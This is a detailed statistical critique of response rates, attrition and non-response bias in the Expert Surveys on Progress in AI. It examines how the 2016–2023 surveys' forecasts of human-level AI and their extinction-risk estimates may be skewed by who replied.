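Almost all of the loss came from the 214 people with no forecasts. Some of them may never have seen the questions, because a technical error left questions out of the survey for part of the sample in September and October 2019. The team emailed a corrected version in March 2020. A software fault that removes questions at random only shrinks the sample, but people who ignored the corrected version, or who saw the forecasting questions and declined to guess, may differ from those who answered. The published figure of 214 combines all these cases.

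The formula for coverage error also applies to missing answers. The 214 people who didn't answer the question were 41% of respondents, so if their average date for human-level machine intelligence would have been ten years later than the others', the average among those who answered would be about four years too early.

Questions about when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as writing a *New York Times* bestseller, had even fewer answers. Each person in the 2019 survey received three of these questions, and each question got 36.5 forecasts on average. Quoting one of the resulting dates as the view of 524 researchers overstates the sample about fourteenfold.

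### Questions that go to a random few

Some small samples are deliberate. The ESPAI has too many questions for one person to answer, so most questions are each sent to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2022, one group estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Of the survey's 738 respondents, 149 answered the first question and 162 answered the second.

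Readers sometimes take such numbers as a sign that most people refused to answer. In fact a random draw decided who saw each question, so worried and unworried respondents had the same chance of getting it. If the organisers repeated the draw many times, the average answer of the chosen group would centre on the average for all respondents. Any single draw can land above or below it, and the standard error measures how far it typically strays:

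standard error = standard deviation / √(number of answers).

The 149 answers to the first question had a mean of 15.7% and a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points. The standard error is 22.1 / √149 = 1.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. If all 738 people had answered with the same spread, the margin would have been 1.6 points. Random assignment therefore roughly doubled the margin without biasing the estimate.

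This loss of precision mattered when the organisers compared the two questions. Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Yet its mean in 2022 was 20.5%, almost five points higher than the mean for the broader question. AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, or that the more specific story might have felt more plausible. The standard error of the difference was 2.7 points, so noise was a reasonable explanation. In 2023 the broader question received 1,321 answers with a mean of 16.2%, and the narrower one received 661 with a mean of 19.4%. The gap had shrunk to 3.2 points, but its standard error had fallen to 1.2, which makes a gap that large unlikely by chance and suggests that the wording probably does affect the answers.

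### Skipping, leaving and exclusion

**Item non-response** occurs when people see a question but don't answer it. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. This average excludes questions about the respondents themselves, requests for written comments and questions that depended on an earlier answer. The most skipped question was about when machines could fully automate the job of AI researcher, and 90.3% of those who saw it answered. One question had a 100% response rate, probably because the software required an answer to continue.

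The 96% excludes people who quit before reaching a question, so readers also need to know how many finished. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace works through a worst case for the 2023 extinction questions. If the 5% who left early were the least worried respondents, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still a 5% probability.

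By the same test, the median was less secure in the 2022 survey than in the 2023 one. Only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, which was meant for everyone. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and a quarter of them answered 0%. Under the extreme assumption that the other 179 would all have answered 0%, the median for all 738 would be the answer now at the 34th percentile, somewhere between 0% and 5%.

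Organisers also discard some answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues started with 17,793 answers about the timing of HLMI, automation and individual tasks. They removed 555 because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible because an event with a 60% chance of happening within ten years must have at least a 60% chance of happening within twenty. They removed another 117 in which the probabilities added up to 100% and the respondent had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These respondents had probably divided 100% among the dates as if they were competing options. They also removed 568 incomplete answers and 116 that lacked a usable number. In total, they excluded 1,356 answers, or 7.6%, compared with 4.2% in 2022.

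Even sensible rules of this kind can introduce bias. Only people given the fixed-years framing can give probabilities that add up to 100%, and that framing produces later dates. Removing those answers therefore leaves relatively more of the earlier forecasts, unless the analysts give the two framings equal weight, as Grace and colleagues say they did. A rule that accepted only numbers would introduce more bias, because it would remove the strongest sceptics, who wrote "never". The 2023 team kept those answers and entered them as 100 million years.

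### What to publish for each question

A survey's overall response rate does not show how many people contributed to a particular forecast. Grace and colleagues link to a table of how many people saw and answered each question. But in their comparison of HLMI forecasts across waves, the 2016 count of 259 answers was taken before the analysts removed unusable ones, while the counts for 2022 (461) and 2023 (1,714) were taken afterwards.

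A full account would give figures for each question at every stage from invitation to analysis, separately for each version of the wording. The numbers below are invented.

| Figure to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| People on the original list | 13,000 |
| People invited, and invitations that bounced | 12,000, of which 1,000 bounced |
| People who answered at least one question, and who finished | 1,800 and 1,700 |
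| Respondents randomly assigned to this question | 600 |
| Respondents who saw it | 570 |
| Respondents who answered it | 540 |
| Answers excluded, by reason | 12 contradictory, 8 incomplete |
| Answers analysed, with their standard deviation | 520, standard deviation 30 years |
| Treatment of "never" | Kept, as a date beyond the end of the chart |

The random draw left 1,200 of the 1,800 respondents out of this forecast, which only widens the margin of error. Another 80 were assigned the question but left the survey, skipped the question or gave an unusable answer. They are 13% of the 600 people assigned the question, so if they would have given dates 15 years later than everyone else, the average forecast would be two years too early.

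## Testing whether non-respondents think differently

About 85% of the researchers invited to the 2023 ESPAI did not reply. Organisers rarely know how non-respondents would have answered, so they look for indirect evidence of **non-response bias**.

### How large the bias can be

Let r be the response rate, R the average answer among respondents, and N the average answer that non-respondents would have given. The average for everyone invited is then

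A = r × R + (1 − r) × N.

Subtracting this from the respondents' average gives the bias:

R − A = (1 − r) × (R − N).

Non-response bias follows the same formula as coverage error, with the share of people who did not reply replacing the share missing from the list. If 15% reply and respondents expect HLMI five years later on average than non-respondents, the survey's average is 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 years too late. The same difference would give a bias of 4.8 years at a 4% response rate and 2.5 years at 50%.

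Subtracting one wave from another removes non-response bias only if the bias is constant. If the gap between respondents' and non-respondents' average forecasts grew from three years to five while the response rate stayed at 15%, the respondents' average would move by 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 years even if nobody changed their mind.

Organisers know r and R but not N, though if N is a percentage, it must lie between 0% and 100%. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The share of everyone invited who held that view could be anywhere from 5.7% (0.15 × 38%), if no non-respondents held it, to 90.7% (5.7% + 85%), if all of them did.

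Both ends of that range are logically possible but would require very unusual response patterns. The true share would be 6% if every researcher with this view replied and about one in ten of the others did. It would be 91% if everyone without the view replied and about one in sixteen of those who held it did. No large group replies in full to an emailed survey, if only because some people never see the message. Smaller differences in response rates are more realistic and can still matter.

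| Chance that people with the view replied, compared with others | Their response rate | Others' response rate | True share with the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 10% | 21% | 55% |
| Equal | 15% | 15% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as high | 20% | 13% | 29% |
| Twice as high | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Three times as high | 34% | 11% | 17% |

### Why a higher response rate may not help

Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, pooled 59 studies that had independent information about non-respondents, such as official records. Across 959 estimates, a survey's non-response rate poorly predicted the bias in its results. Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey. Brick and Tourangeau (2017) reanalysed these data in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias* and found a stronger relationship after averaging the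 biases within each survey. A high response rate therefore seems to offer some protection against bias overall, but it doesn't show whether the result for a particular question is biased.

A higher response rate does not necessarily reduce non-response bias. Suppose a quarter of researchers are worried about AI. If 20% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others reply to one survey, the response rate is 12.5% and 40% of respondents are worried. If 80% of the worried researchers and 40% of the others reply to another, the response rate is 50%, but 40% of respondents are still worried. Both surveys overstate the share of worried researchers by 15 percentage points, because worried researchers were twice as likely as the others to reply.

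More generally, let p be each person's probability of replying and y their answer. For a large sample,

bias ≈ covariance of p and y / average of p.

The covariance measures how much p and y rise and fall together. In the first survey it is 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.01875. Dividing this by 0.125 gives 0.15, the same 15 points.

Because the formula depends on y, each question has its own bias. If worry about extinction makes people more likely to reply but is unrelated to when they expect HLMI, the survey will overstate worry without biasing the expected HLMI date. Evidence that the answers to one question are unbiased does not show that the answers to the others are.

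### Comparing jobs, citations and other public records

Many researchers have a public web page, so organisers can look up facts about people who never replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to compare 406 respondents to the 2016 survey with a random sample of 399 non-respondents. This group of respondents is larger than the published count of 352. Respondents and non-respondents differed little in citation count, seniority, gender or country of origin.

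Later surveys found larger differences. Zhang and colleagues compared the groups' h-indexes in 2019. A researcher has an h-index of 15 if 15 of their papers have at least 15 citations each.

| Survey | Respondents compared with non-respondents |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country |
| 2019, main sample | Mean h-index 14.4 against 19.7; 80% against 68% in academia; 91% against 89% male |
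| 2023 | Relative response of 61% for industry researchers, 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia |

The two versions of the 2023 paper define some of these percentages differently. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues describe industry researchers as 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, but in the October 2025 journal version they describe this group as 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The change makes little difference, because with an overall response rate of 15%, the first definition implies that about 9% of industry researchers replied and the second implies just under 10%.

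A trait biases the result only if it is related both to replying and to the answer. For an average, a single trait contributes

error = (share of respondents with the trait − share of everyone invited with it) × (average answer of people with the trait − average answer of the rest).

In 2019, 20% of the researchers invited responded. Academics made up 80% of respondents and 68% of non-respondents, or 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 68% = 70.4% of everyone invited, so they were overrepresented among respondents by 9.6 percentage points. If academics expected human-level machine intelligence ten years later than other researchers, the average forecast would be about one year too late. Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias", and this calculation supports that conclusion for job type.

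Women's lower response rate in 2023 would also have had little effect on the survey's average. Respondents' answers suggest that women expect less extreme outcomes from HLMI, good or bad. But only around one in ten of the researchers were women, and if they replied at 66% of the average rate, they made up 6.6% of respondents instead of 10%. Even if their average probability of an extremely bad outcome were ten percentage points lower than men's, their under-representation would raise the survey's average by only about a third of a percentage point.

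Highly cited researchers also replied less often, but those who did reply had opinions close to everyone else's. Grace and colleagues found that 59.0% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. The figure was 48% among respondents who had worked in their current field for at least 20 years. If many long-serving researchers did not reply, the survey would slightly overstate how worried researchers are.

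Industry researchers, women and highly cited authors all replied roughly a third less often than average, so the claim in the journal version's abstract that "most groups responded at similar rates" is generous. The argument that these gaps had little effect on the answers is more convincing.

The comparisons also have limited precision. The 2023 figures come from 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Suppose women were 7% of respondents (about 26 people) and 10.5% of non-respondents (about 62). The ratio of these shares would be about two-thirds, but its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 1.0. A sample of this size could therefore miss or exaggerate a moderate difference in a small group.

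A larger problem is that public records seldom contain people's opinions. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as unworried ones in every job, country and age group, respondents could match non-respondents on every trait in the table and the survey would still overstate worry. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2016 paper, where they rule out a large bias only from differences in the traits they measured.

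### Reweighting the answers

When a group replies less often than others, analysts can give more weight to each answer from that group. The weight is the group's share of everyone invited divided by its share of respondents. To account for several traits at once, analysts can either weight each combination of traits this way or estimate each person's probability of replying and weight their answers by the inverse of that probability.

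Region of first degree is a useful example because in 2023 it was related both to whether people replied and to their HLMI forecasts. Of the 1,609 people in Grace and colleagues' comparison of HLMI forecasts by region, 624 (38.8%) had taken their first degree in Asia. According to AI Impacts, this group replied at 84% of the average rate, so they should make up about 38.8% / 0.84 = 46.2% of everyone invited. Each of their answers gets a weight of 1 / 0.84 = 1.19, and everyone else's gets 0.88.

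The Asian-educated group expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others, so raising its share by 7.4 percentage points makes the combined date about 0.074 × 11 = 0.8 years earlier. This estimate is approximate because the ESPAI averages probability curves instead of dates. It also depends on AI Impacts' description of the group, since the journal paper applies the 84% to people in Asia, many of whom may have studied elsewhere.

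Weighting makes estimates less precise because some people's answers count for more than others'. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights.

Here it gives about 1,573 people instead of 1,609, a negligible loss. The loss grows when weights are very unequal. If a survey has to give a handful of company researchers a weight of 10, they can determine much of the result.

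Reweighting also depends on respondents in each group thinking like the non-respondents in that group. In the earlier example with 20% and 10% response rates, suppose worried researchers are equally common in every region. Weighting by region would leave the share of worried respondents at 40%, although the true share is 25%. Similarly, weighting that corrects for an excess of academics can still leave an excess of worried academics, which the organisers can correct only if they know how many they invited.

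### Asking non-respondents again

The most direct test is to recontact people who did not reply and persuade some of them to answer. Müller and Bostrom approached 28 non-respondents after their 2012/13 poll and got three replies.

Three answers provide very little evidence. Even if 63% of all non-respondents expected HLMI by 2050, there would be about a 5% chance (0.37³) of drawing three who did not. In the follow-up, 25 of the 28 still did not answer, and the three who did may have had more in common with the original respondents than with the other 25.

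A larger follow-up could work much better. Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey reply and give an average date of 2050. The organisers choose 200 non-respondents at random, send them a single question with a large payment, and telephone those who do not answer. If 120 reply with an average date of 2056, the best estimate for everyone invited is

0.15 × 2050 + 0.85 × 2056 = 2055.1.

Without the correction, the survey's estimate would have been about five years too early. The follow-up reduces the unrepresented share of everyone invited from 85% to 34%, because 40% of the non-respondents remain unrepresented. Random selection is essential because contacting only people the organisers know would create a new bias.

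Organisers can also ask people why they declined. In 2024, AI Impacts included a link for this in its emails, but only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including campaigning to slow AI down and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Refusals of this kind therefore need not all bias the results in the same direction. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share giving such a reason would run from about 2% to 48%. Grace also points out that "no time" can hide a difference of opinion, because a more worried person might have found the time.

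### Early, late and paid replies

Organisers can get some evidence from respondents alone by comparing people who answered the first email with people who needed reminders. This assumes that late repliers resemble non-respondents, since they would not have responded if the survey had closed earlier. The 2022 ESPAI would suit this comparison because about half its replies came after reminders.

Suppose 8% of the people invited answer at once and give an average date of 2050, and another 9% answer after reminders and give an average of 2053. The average among all respondents is 2051.6. If everyone who never replied would give the same average as the late repliers, the average for all those invited is 0.08 × 2050 + 0.92 × 2053 = 2052.8, so the survey's average is about a year too early.

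This assumption may be wrong. Someone who answers a third reminder may have been travelling when the first email arrived, while someone who ignores every reminder may object to the survey. Events can also change opinions between early and late replies, though this was less of a problem in 2023, when the main survey was open for only nine days. Grace and colleagues do not compare early and late repliers in their appendix on participation bias.

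A randomised payment gives better evidence about reluctant people. Suppose 1,000 researchers receive an offer of payment, of whom 20% reply with an average waiting time of 40 years until HLMI. Another 1,000 receive no offer, of whom 10% reply with an average of 35 years. If payment only adds respondents and doesn't change anyone's answers, the average among the additional people is

(0.20 × 40 − 0.10 × 35) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 45 years.

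The people who took part only for the money would then expect HLMI to arrive ten years later than those who replied without payment. But the test needs large groups. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 years, the 45-year estimate has a standard error of about five years. The test also can't measure the views of people who refuse even when offered money.

The 2023 payment pilot had groups of about this size, but only answers from its first four days could support a clean comparison. Keeping a small group unpaid until the survey closed would have produced more useful evidence about bias, though fewer people would have replied.

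### Did worried researchers reply more often?

The answers on human extinction have drawn the most criticism. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (Stokel-Walker, 2024) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association behind the AAAI conference, declined to take the 2023 survey. He complained that many of its questions came from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe. If researchers who share his opinion tend to decline and worried researchers tend to accept, the survey will exaggerate concern.

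AI Impacts replied in its October 2025 FAQ that "massive bias" in who responds is very unlikely to explain the survey's headline result, a median probability of at least 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad. But the bias would not need to be massive to explain it. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were 1.37 times (57.8 / 42.2) as likely to reply as the others, they would be only half of everyone invited. This would happen with response rates of about 17% for them and 13% for the others, and any wider gap would put the true median below 5%.

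The broader finding that many researchers take the risk seriously is harder to overturn. Even if people who put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to reply as others, they would still make up about 41% of everyone invited.

The organisers' main precaution was to write vague invitations, so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they replied. The 2016 email did not mention the survey's content or goals. The 2023 email gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", and the opening page of AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire mentioned only "progress in artificial intelligence".

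This probably kept many people from deciding whether to take part based on their views about risk, but the concealment was incomplete because the 2023 emails linked to earlier surveys and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations. AI Impacts answers that the linked pages did not feature extinction prominently. The wording also did not hide that the survey was about the future of AI, so it could still attract people with strong opinions about when HLMI will arrive.

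Some of the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing may also have decided against taking part after seeing the questions. They could see only the first three pages of questions before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. AI Impacts concludes that there was little room for bias at this stage. In the extreme case that all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 49.1%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. The real effect should be much smaller, because many of them probably left for reasons unrelated to their views on AI.

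AI Impacts also argues that if many sceptics had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, more respondents would have quit on reaching those questions, but very few did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who have already spent ten minutes on a survey have a reason to finish it that they didn't have when they read the invitation.

Another explanation is that the respondents included many people who work on AI safety. AI Impacts thinks such people were probably more likely to take part, and a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" (explained in the questionnaire as "a particular interest of mine") about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 7.6% said the same about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

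These people could not have produced the 5% median. Even if every one of the 10.3% had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, removing them all would leave

(57.8 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) = 53%

of the remaining respondents doing so. This settles the narrow claim that a small group of enthusiasts created the result. It does not show whether respondents in general were more interested than non-respondents, because nobody asked the non-respondents. It also leaves out people who chose the next option down, which described having thought enough to have their own views.

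AI Impacts addresses that second group by looking only at respondents who had given the topic little or very little thought and had discussed it a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was also 5%. This is AI Impacts' strongest reply, since people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. But it still compares respondents only with other respondents. Among researchers who had thought little about AI risk, those who replied may have been more open to the idea than those who deleted the email.

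A median can also hide differences within a group. On the extinction questions, respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9%, so having too many of them in the sample would raise the average even if the overall median stayed at 5%. It is hard to tell by how much, because a table in the journal version appears to contain an error. It reports that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject, and 34% of the 621 who had thought little, put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. That is about 1,000 people, almost all of the 38% of respondents who gave at least 10%, so practically nobody in the middle group could have held that view.

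In the main text of the journal version, Grace and colleagues write that the low numbers for prior interest "count against" the idea that the future of AI was an ideological issue for a large proportion of respondents. The appendix keeps the preprint's stronger wording, that the numbers seem to "rule out" this possibility. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because people can have a firm ideological position on a subject without having thought about it a great deal.

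AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their views, and considers it unlikely that they make up as many as 10% of non-respondents. If they did, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would be 0.915 × 57.8% = 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%. It could fall below 5% if other sceptics were also mildly reluctant to respond.

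### Organisers and funders

Invitees who recognise the organisers may guess what the survey is about. In the informal 2022 trials, Grace also tried the names of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both known for their work on the dangers of advanced AI. No affiliation seemed to change the response rate systematically. But a name that attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptical ones would change the results without changing the response rate. A better test would assign names at random to large groups and compare the groups' answers as well as their response rates.

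AI Impacts offers some other evidence that recognition mattered little. Only four respondents mentioned Grace's name in their written comments in 2024, and two of them said they knew of her. But this count leaves out anyone who recognised her name and ignored the email. The 2016 survey is more useful evidence because it took place when AI Impacts was almost unknown, yet it produced the same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome as the 2023 survey.

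Critics are also concerned about the funders. The preprint lists Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has financed much research on AI risk, and the journal version adds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports such work. AI Impacts replies that money for these surveys has been easy to find, so the organisers had little reason to please any funder. Much of the money went to respondents, and it would have made no sense for the organisers to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias while trying to create it.

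This is a reasonable answer to the accusation of deliberate manipulation. But organisers who care about extinction may unintentionally choose questions that put off people who do not. The 2023 team published its questions and registered its analysis in advance, which lets critics examine those choices, but the survey still lacks answers from any researchers who declined because of them.

The 2019 survey is a partial outside check on the ESPAI. Zhang and colleagues worked from a different institution, though two of them had helped write the 2016 paper and Open Philanthropy was also among their funders. Their median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance, compared with 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI waves, so a shared funder evidently did not guarantee the higher figure. The lower figure could reflect differences in who replied, the year or the wording, so it does not prove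 that the ESPAI attracted too many worried researchers. But it is a good reason to treat the exact 5% as less certain than the ESPAI's narrow margins of error suggest.

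## Asking the 2016 respondents again: how 352 people became 49

Unlike people who ignore a first survey, people who drop out between waves leave the organisers with one set of answers. In autumn 2019, about three years and four months after the 2016 ESPAI, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 of its respondents to ask for their forecasts again. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before with forecasts of AI progress. They received 84 replies, which gave 49 matched pairs of HLMI forecasts.

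### Keeping the question the same

A difference between a person's two answers shows a change of mind only if the question stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the 2016 definition of HLMI for the people they recontacted, instead of the newer one they gave the main sample. In every matched pair, the person also answered in the same framing both times.

In the fixed-years framing, the 2016 questionnaire asked for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, while its other questions used 10, 20 and 50. The 40 was a typo, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Zhang and colleagues corrected it to 50 for the main sample but sensibly kept it at 40 for the recontact sample, because a probability for 40 years can't be compared directly with one for 50.

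The questions about milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, changed much more. Respondents estimated when a task would be feasible in 2016, but when it would be "achieved and made public" in 2019, which may happen later. The fixed-years version switched from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10. The history essay went from high-school to college level, and the LEGO-building robot could now use specialised hardware. A person could therefore give a new date without having changed their mind.

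### How many were left at each stage

| Stage | People | Share of the 352 | Share of the 1,634 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited in 2016 | 1,634 | – | 100% |
| Replied in 2016 | 352 | 100% | 22% |
| Replied again in 2019 | 84 | 24% | 5% |
| Matched pair on whether HLMI would be good or bad | 68 | 19% | 4% |
| Matched pair on the date of HLMI | 49 | 14% | 3% |
| Matched pair on at least one milestone | 41 | 12% | 3% |

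The 49 people agreed to take part twice, so any non-response bias in the 2016 survey carries over to them, and attrition can add further bias.

Of the 49 respondents, 27 answered questions in the fixed-probabilities framing and 22 in the fixed-years framing, so an analyst who compares the original answers instead of fitted curves has two smaller samples.

The samples for the milestone forecasts are even smaller. The 2016 respondents made 659 forecasts for the 18 milestones that both surveys covered, and 88 of these (13%) can be paired with a forecast the same person made in 2019, an average of about five pairs per milestone. Zhang and colleagues write that every milestone had fewer than ten pairs, but their table lists ten for translation. The other 17 had fewer than ten, and the bestseller milestone had one.

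### Why people and answers go missing

In *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, Wagner, Leissou and colleagues divide attrition into three steps. The organisers may fail to find a person, get no response despite having the right address, or reach the person and be turned down. Although the review concerns studies of older people, the steps apply equally to surveys of researchers.

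Finding the 2016 respondents again in 2019 was probably difficult. University addresses often stop working when someone leaves, and many respondents were at a career stage when people move. Grace and colleagues found that respondents had started their doctorates an average of 8.6 years before the 2016 survey and had a median career length of six years. By 2019, many of the students and postdoctoral researchers among them would have been working somewhere else.

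Others presumably saw the email and chose not to take part. The 2019 questionnaire, which also covered AI governance and immigration, took a median of 17.4 minutes, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a companion paper on the same survey. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes. In 2019 the organisers gave one respondent in ten a $250 gift card, an average of $25 per respondent.

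Wagner and colleagues warn that organisers often can't tell these causes apart, because they get no reply whether the person has abandoned the inbox or read the invitation and lost interest. Zhang and colleagues report the 268 people who didn't reply as a single group, so it is unclear how many saw the invitation. It is also unclear how many had left for good, because panel members often skip one wave and return for the next, which a study with only two waves cannot detect.

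The 24% response rate among the 2016 respondents is surprisingly low, since people who have answered one survey are usually much more likely to answer another. The main sample, mostly people the team had never surveyed, had a published rate of 20%. Old addresses may explain part of the low recontact rate, since the addresses for that sample were at least three years old, while those for the main sample came from 2018 conference papers.

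Another 35 people replied in 2019 but did not provide a matched pair of HLMI forecasts. The 2016 survey was confidential but evidently not anonymous, because Zhang and colleagues matched 68 people's answers on whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity. Since 84 people replied in total, records that could not be linked explain at most 16 of the 35 missing pairs.

The random allocation of questions in 2016 probably explains more. It suits a one-off survey but becomes costly when the organisers return, because some respondents had forecast the full automation of labour and never gave a date for HLMI. The 2016 survey collected only 259 HLMI answers, so if the 84 people were typical, about

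84 × 259 / 352 = 62

of them had an earlier answer to compare. The remaining 13 or so losses would then come from people who skipped the question in 2019, gave unusable answers or had records that could not be linked.

The same design limited the number of milestone pairs. In 2016 each respondent received a random four of 32 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues kept only 18 of those tasks. The average respondent therefore had 4 × 18 / 32 = 2.25 forecasts that could be paired with a later one. Even if all 352 people had replied, a typical milestone would have had fewer than 40 pairs.

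### Who dropped out

Zhang and colleagues compared the people who replied in 2019 with those who did not, using public records that the 2016 team had collected.

| Trait | Did not reply in 2019 | Replied in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 29% | 14% |
| First degree in North America | 20% | 30% |
| First degree in Europe | 22% | 27% |
| First degree in the United States | 15% | 28% |
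| First degree in China | 15% | 8% |
| Male | 95% | 94% |
| Mean citations in 2016 | 2,729 | 2,687 |
| Mean year of starting a doctorate | 2007.5 | 2006.6 |

Citation counts, gender and seniority were almost the same in both groups, but where people had studied differed greatly. The gap for Asia was statistically significant even after a Holm correction, which uses a stricter threshold for significance when there are many comparisons.

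Zhang and colleagues then put the traits into a single regression, which estimates how each one relates to replying when the others are held constant. They report that no trait was significantly associated with replying, but they mark as significant at the 5% level the overall F-test, which tests whether all the traits together predict who replies.

The predictors can be jointly significant even if none is individually significant after a Holm correction. With 12 predictors and 472 people, an F-statistic above about 1.77 is significant at the 5% level. The reported value is 1.981, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so the asterisk in the table is right. The strongest predictor was a first degree in the United States, with a coefficient of 0.199 and a standard error of 0.080. Its uncorrected p-value is about 0.013, but a Holm correction across 12 predictors requires the smallest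 p-value to be below 0.05 / 12 = 0.004.

The regression also splits one pattern across several overlapping predictors. Everyone who studied in the United States is also counted under North America, and everyone who studied in China is also counted under Asia. Added together, the coefficients imply that a person with an American degree was about 18 percentage points more likely to reply than an otherwise similar person with a Chinese one. The lack of a significant single predictor therefore does not show that the people who replied resembled those who did not.

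### Why the regression has 472 people

The regression includes 120 more people than the 352 published respondents. Zhang and colleagues describe its subjects as researchers who completed some part of the 2016 survey, so the extra 120 probably started the questionnaire but were not counted in the published total.

The simpler comparison in the table above seems to cover the same 472 people. Grace and colleagues had found the gender of about 395 of their 406 "respondents" and the region where about 372 had earned their first degree. If the full group was 472, gender would be missing for 16% and region for 21%, which matches what Zhang and colleagues report.

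On this reading, about 12 of the 124 people with Asian degrees replied in 2019, or 10%, compared with about 22% of those known to have studied elsewhere. But it also leaves unclear whom the team invited. If they invited all 472, the response rate was 84 / 472 = 18%, not 24%. If they invited only the 352, 120 of the people in the "did not reply" column were never invited.

The companion paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 3,030 people were contacted in 2019, including the 2016 participants. Subtracting the 2,652 in the main sample leaves 378, which matches neither 352 nor 472, so the discrepancy remains. The companion paper also counts the 524 replies out of all 3,030 people, while the forecasting paper counts them out of the main sample alone. If the 524 include the 84 recontacted people, the main sample's response rate was 440 / 2,652 = 17%, not the published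 20%.

### Three kinds of attrition

How well the average change among the 49 represents the original respondents depends on why the others left. Wagner and colleagues distinguish random attrition, which only shrinks the sample, from non-random attrition, which can make it unrepresentative. For a survey about changing opinions, it also helps to separate non-random attrition related to a known trait, such as where people studied, from non-random attrition related to the change in opinion itself.

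A hypothetical panel has 200 researchers. Eighty studied in region A and expect HLMI in 2045, and 120 studied in region B and expect it in 2075. By the second wave, half the people in each region expect it ten years later than they did before, and the other half have not changed their date, so the true average change is five years. Fifty people reply to the second wave, and the table shows what the organisers would find in three cases.

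| Who replies again | From A and B | Their first average | Their second average | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, for comparison | 80 and 120 | 2063 | 2068 | 5 years |
| A random quarter | 20 and 30 | 2063 | 2068 | 5 years |
| 10% of A, 35% of B | 8 and 42 | 2070 | 2075 | 5 years |
| 10% of those who moved, 40% of those who did not | 20 and 30 | 2063 | 2065 | 2 years |

When region determines who stays, the dates are too late in both waves, but the errors cancel when the organisers subtract one wave's date from the other's. Without matched pairs, the change would appear to be 12 years, from 2063 to 2075.

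Region would matter more if the two groups had changed their forecasts by different amounts. Suppose nobody in region A changed their forecast and everyone in region B changed theirs by ten years. The true average change is then six years, but the average among the 8 people from A and 42 from B who answered again is 8.4, because most of them are from B. Reweighting by region can correct this if the few people from region A who answered again changed in the same way as those who didn't.

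In the table's last row, the matched pairs show a change of two years when the panel's true change is five, because people who had changed their minds were less likely to reply. The covariance formula for non-response bias gives the same error when applied to the change in each person's answer. The average probability of replying is 0.25 and its covariance with the change is −0.75, so the bias is −0.75 / 0.25 = −3 years. The organisers could not detect this bias from the first wave, because the people who stayed have the same mix of regions and the same starting average as the full panel.

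### What the 2016 answers reveal about the 49

Attrition in the recontact sample appears to be related to where respondents earned their degrees. Those with Asian degrees were the most likely to drop out, and they had also given the earliest forecasts. In 2016, they expected HLMI in 30 years, while respondents with North American degrees expected it in 74.

The 49 people who answered again had given somewhat later dates in 2016 than the full sample, with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062 instead of 2058. The difference appeared in both framings. The 27 people in the fixed-probabilities group had a median of 47 years until HLMI was 50% likely, compared with 40 years for everyone in that framing. The 22 in the fixed-years group gave HLMI a median chance of 22% within 40 years, compared with 30% for everyone in that framing.

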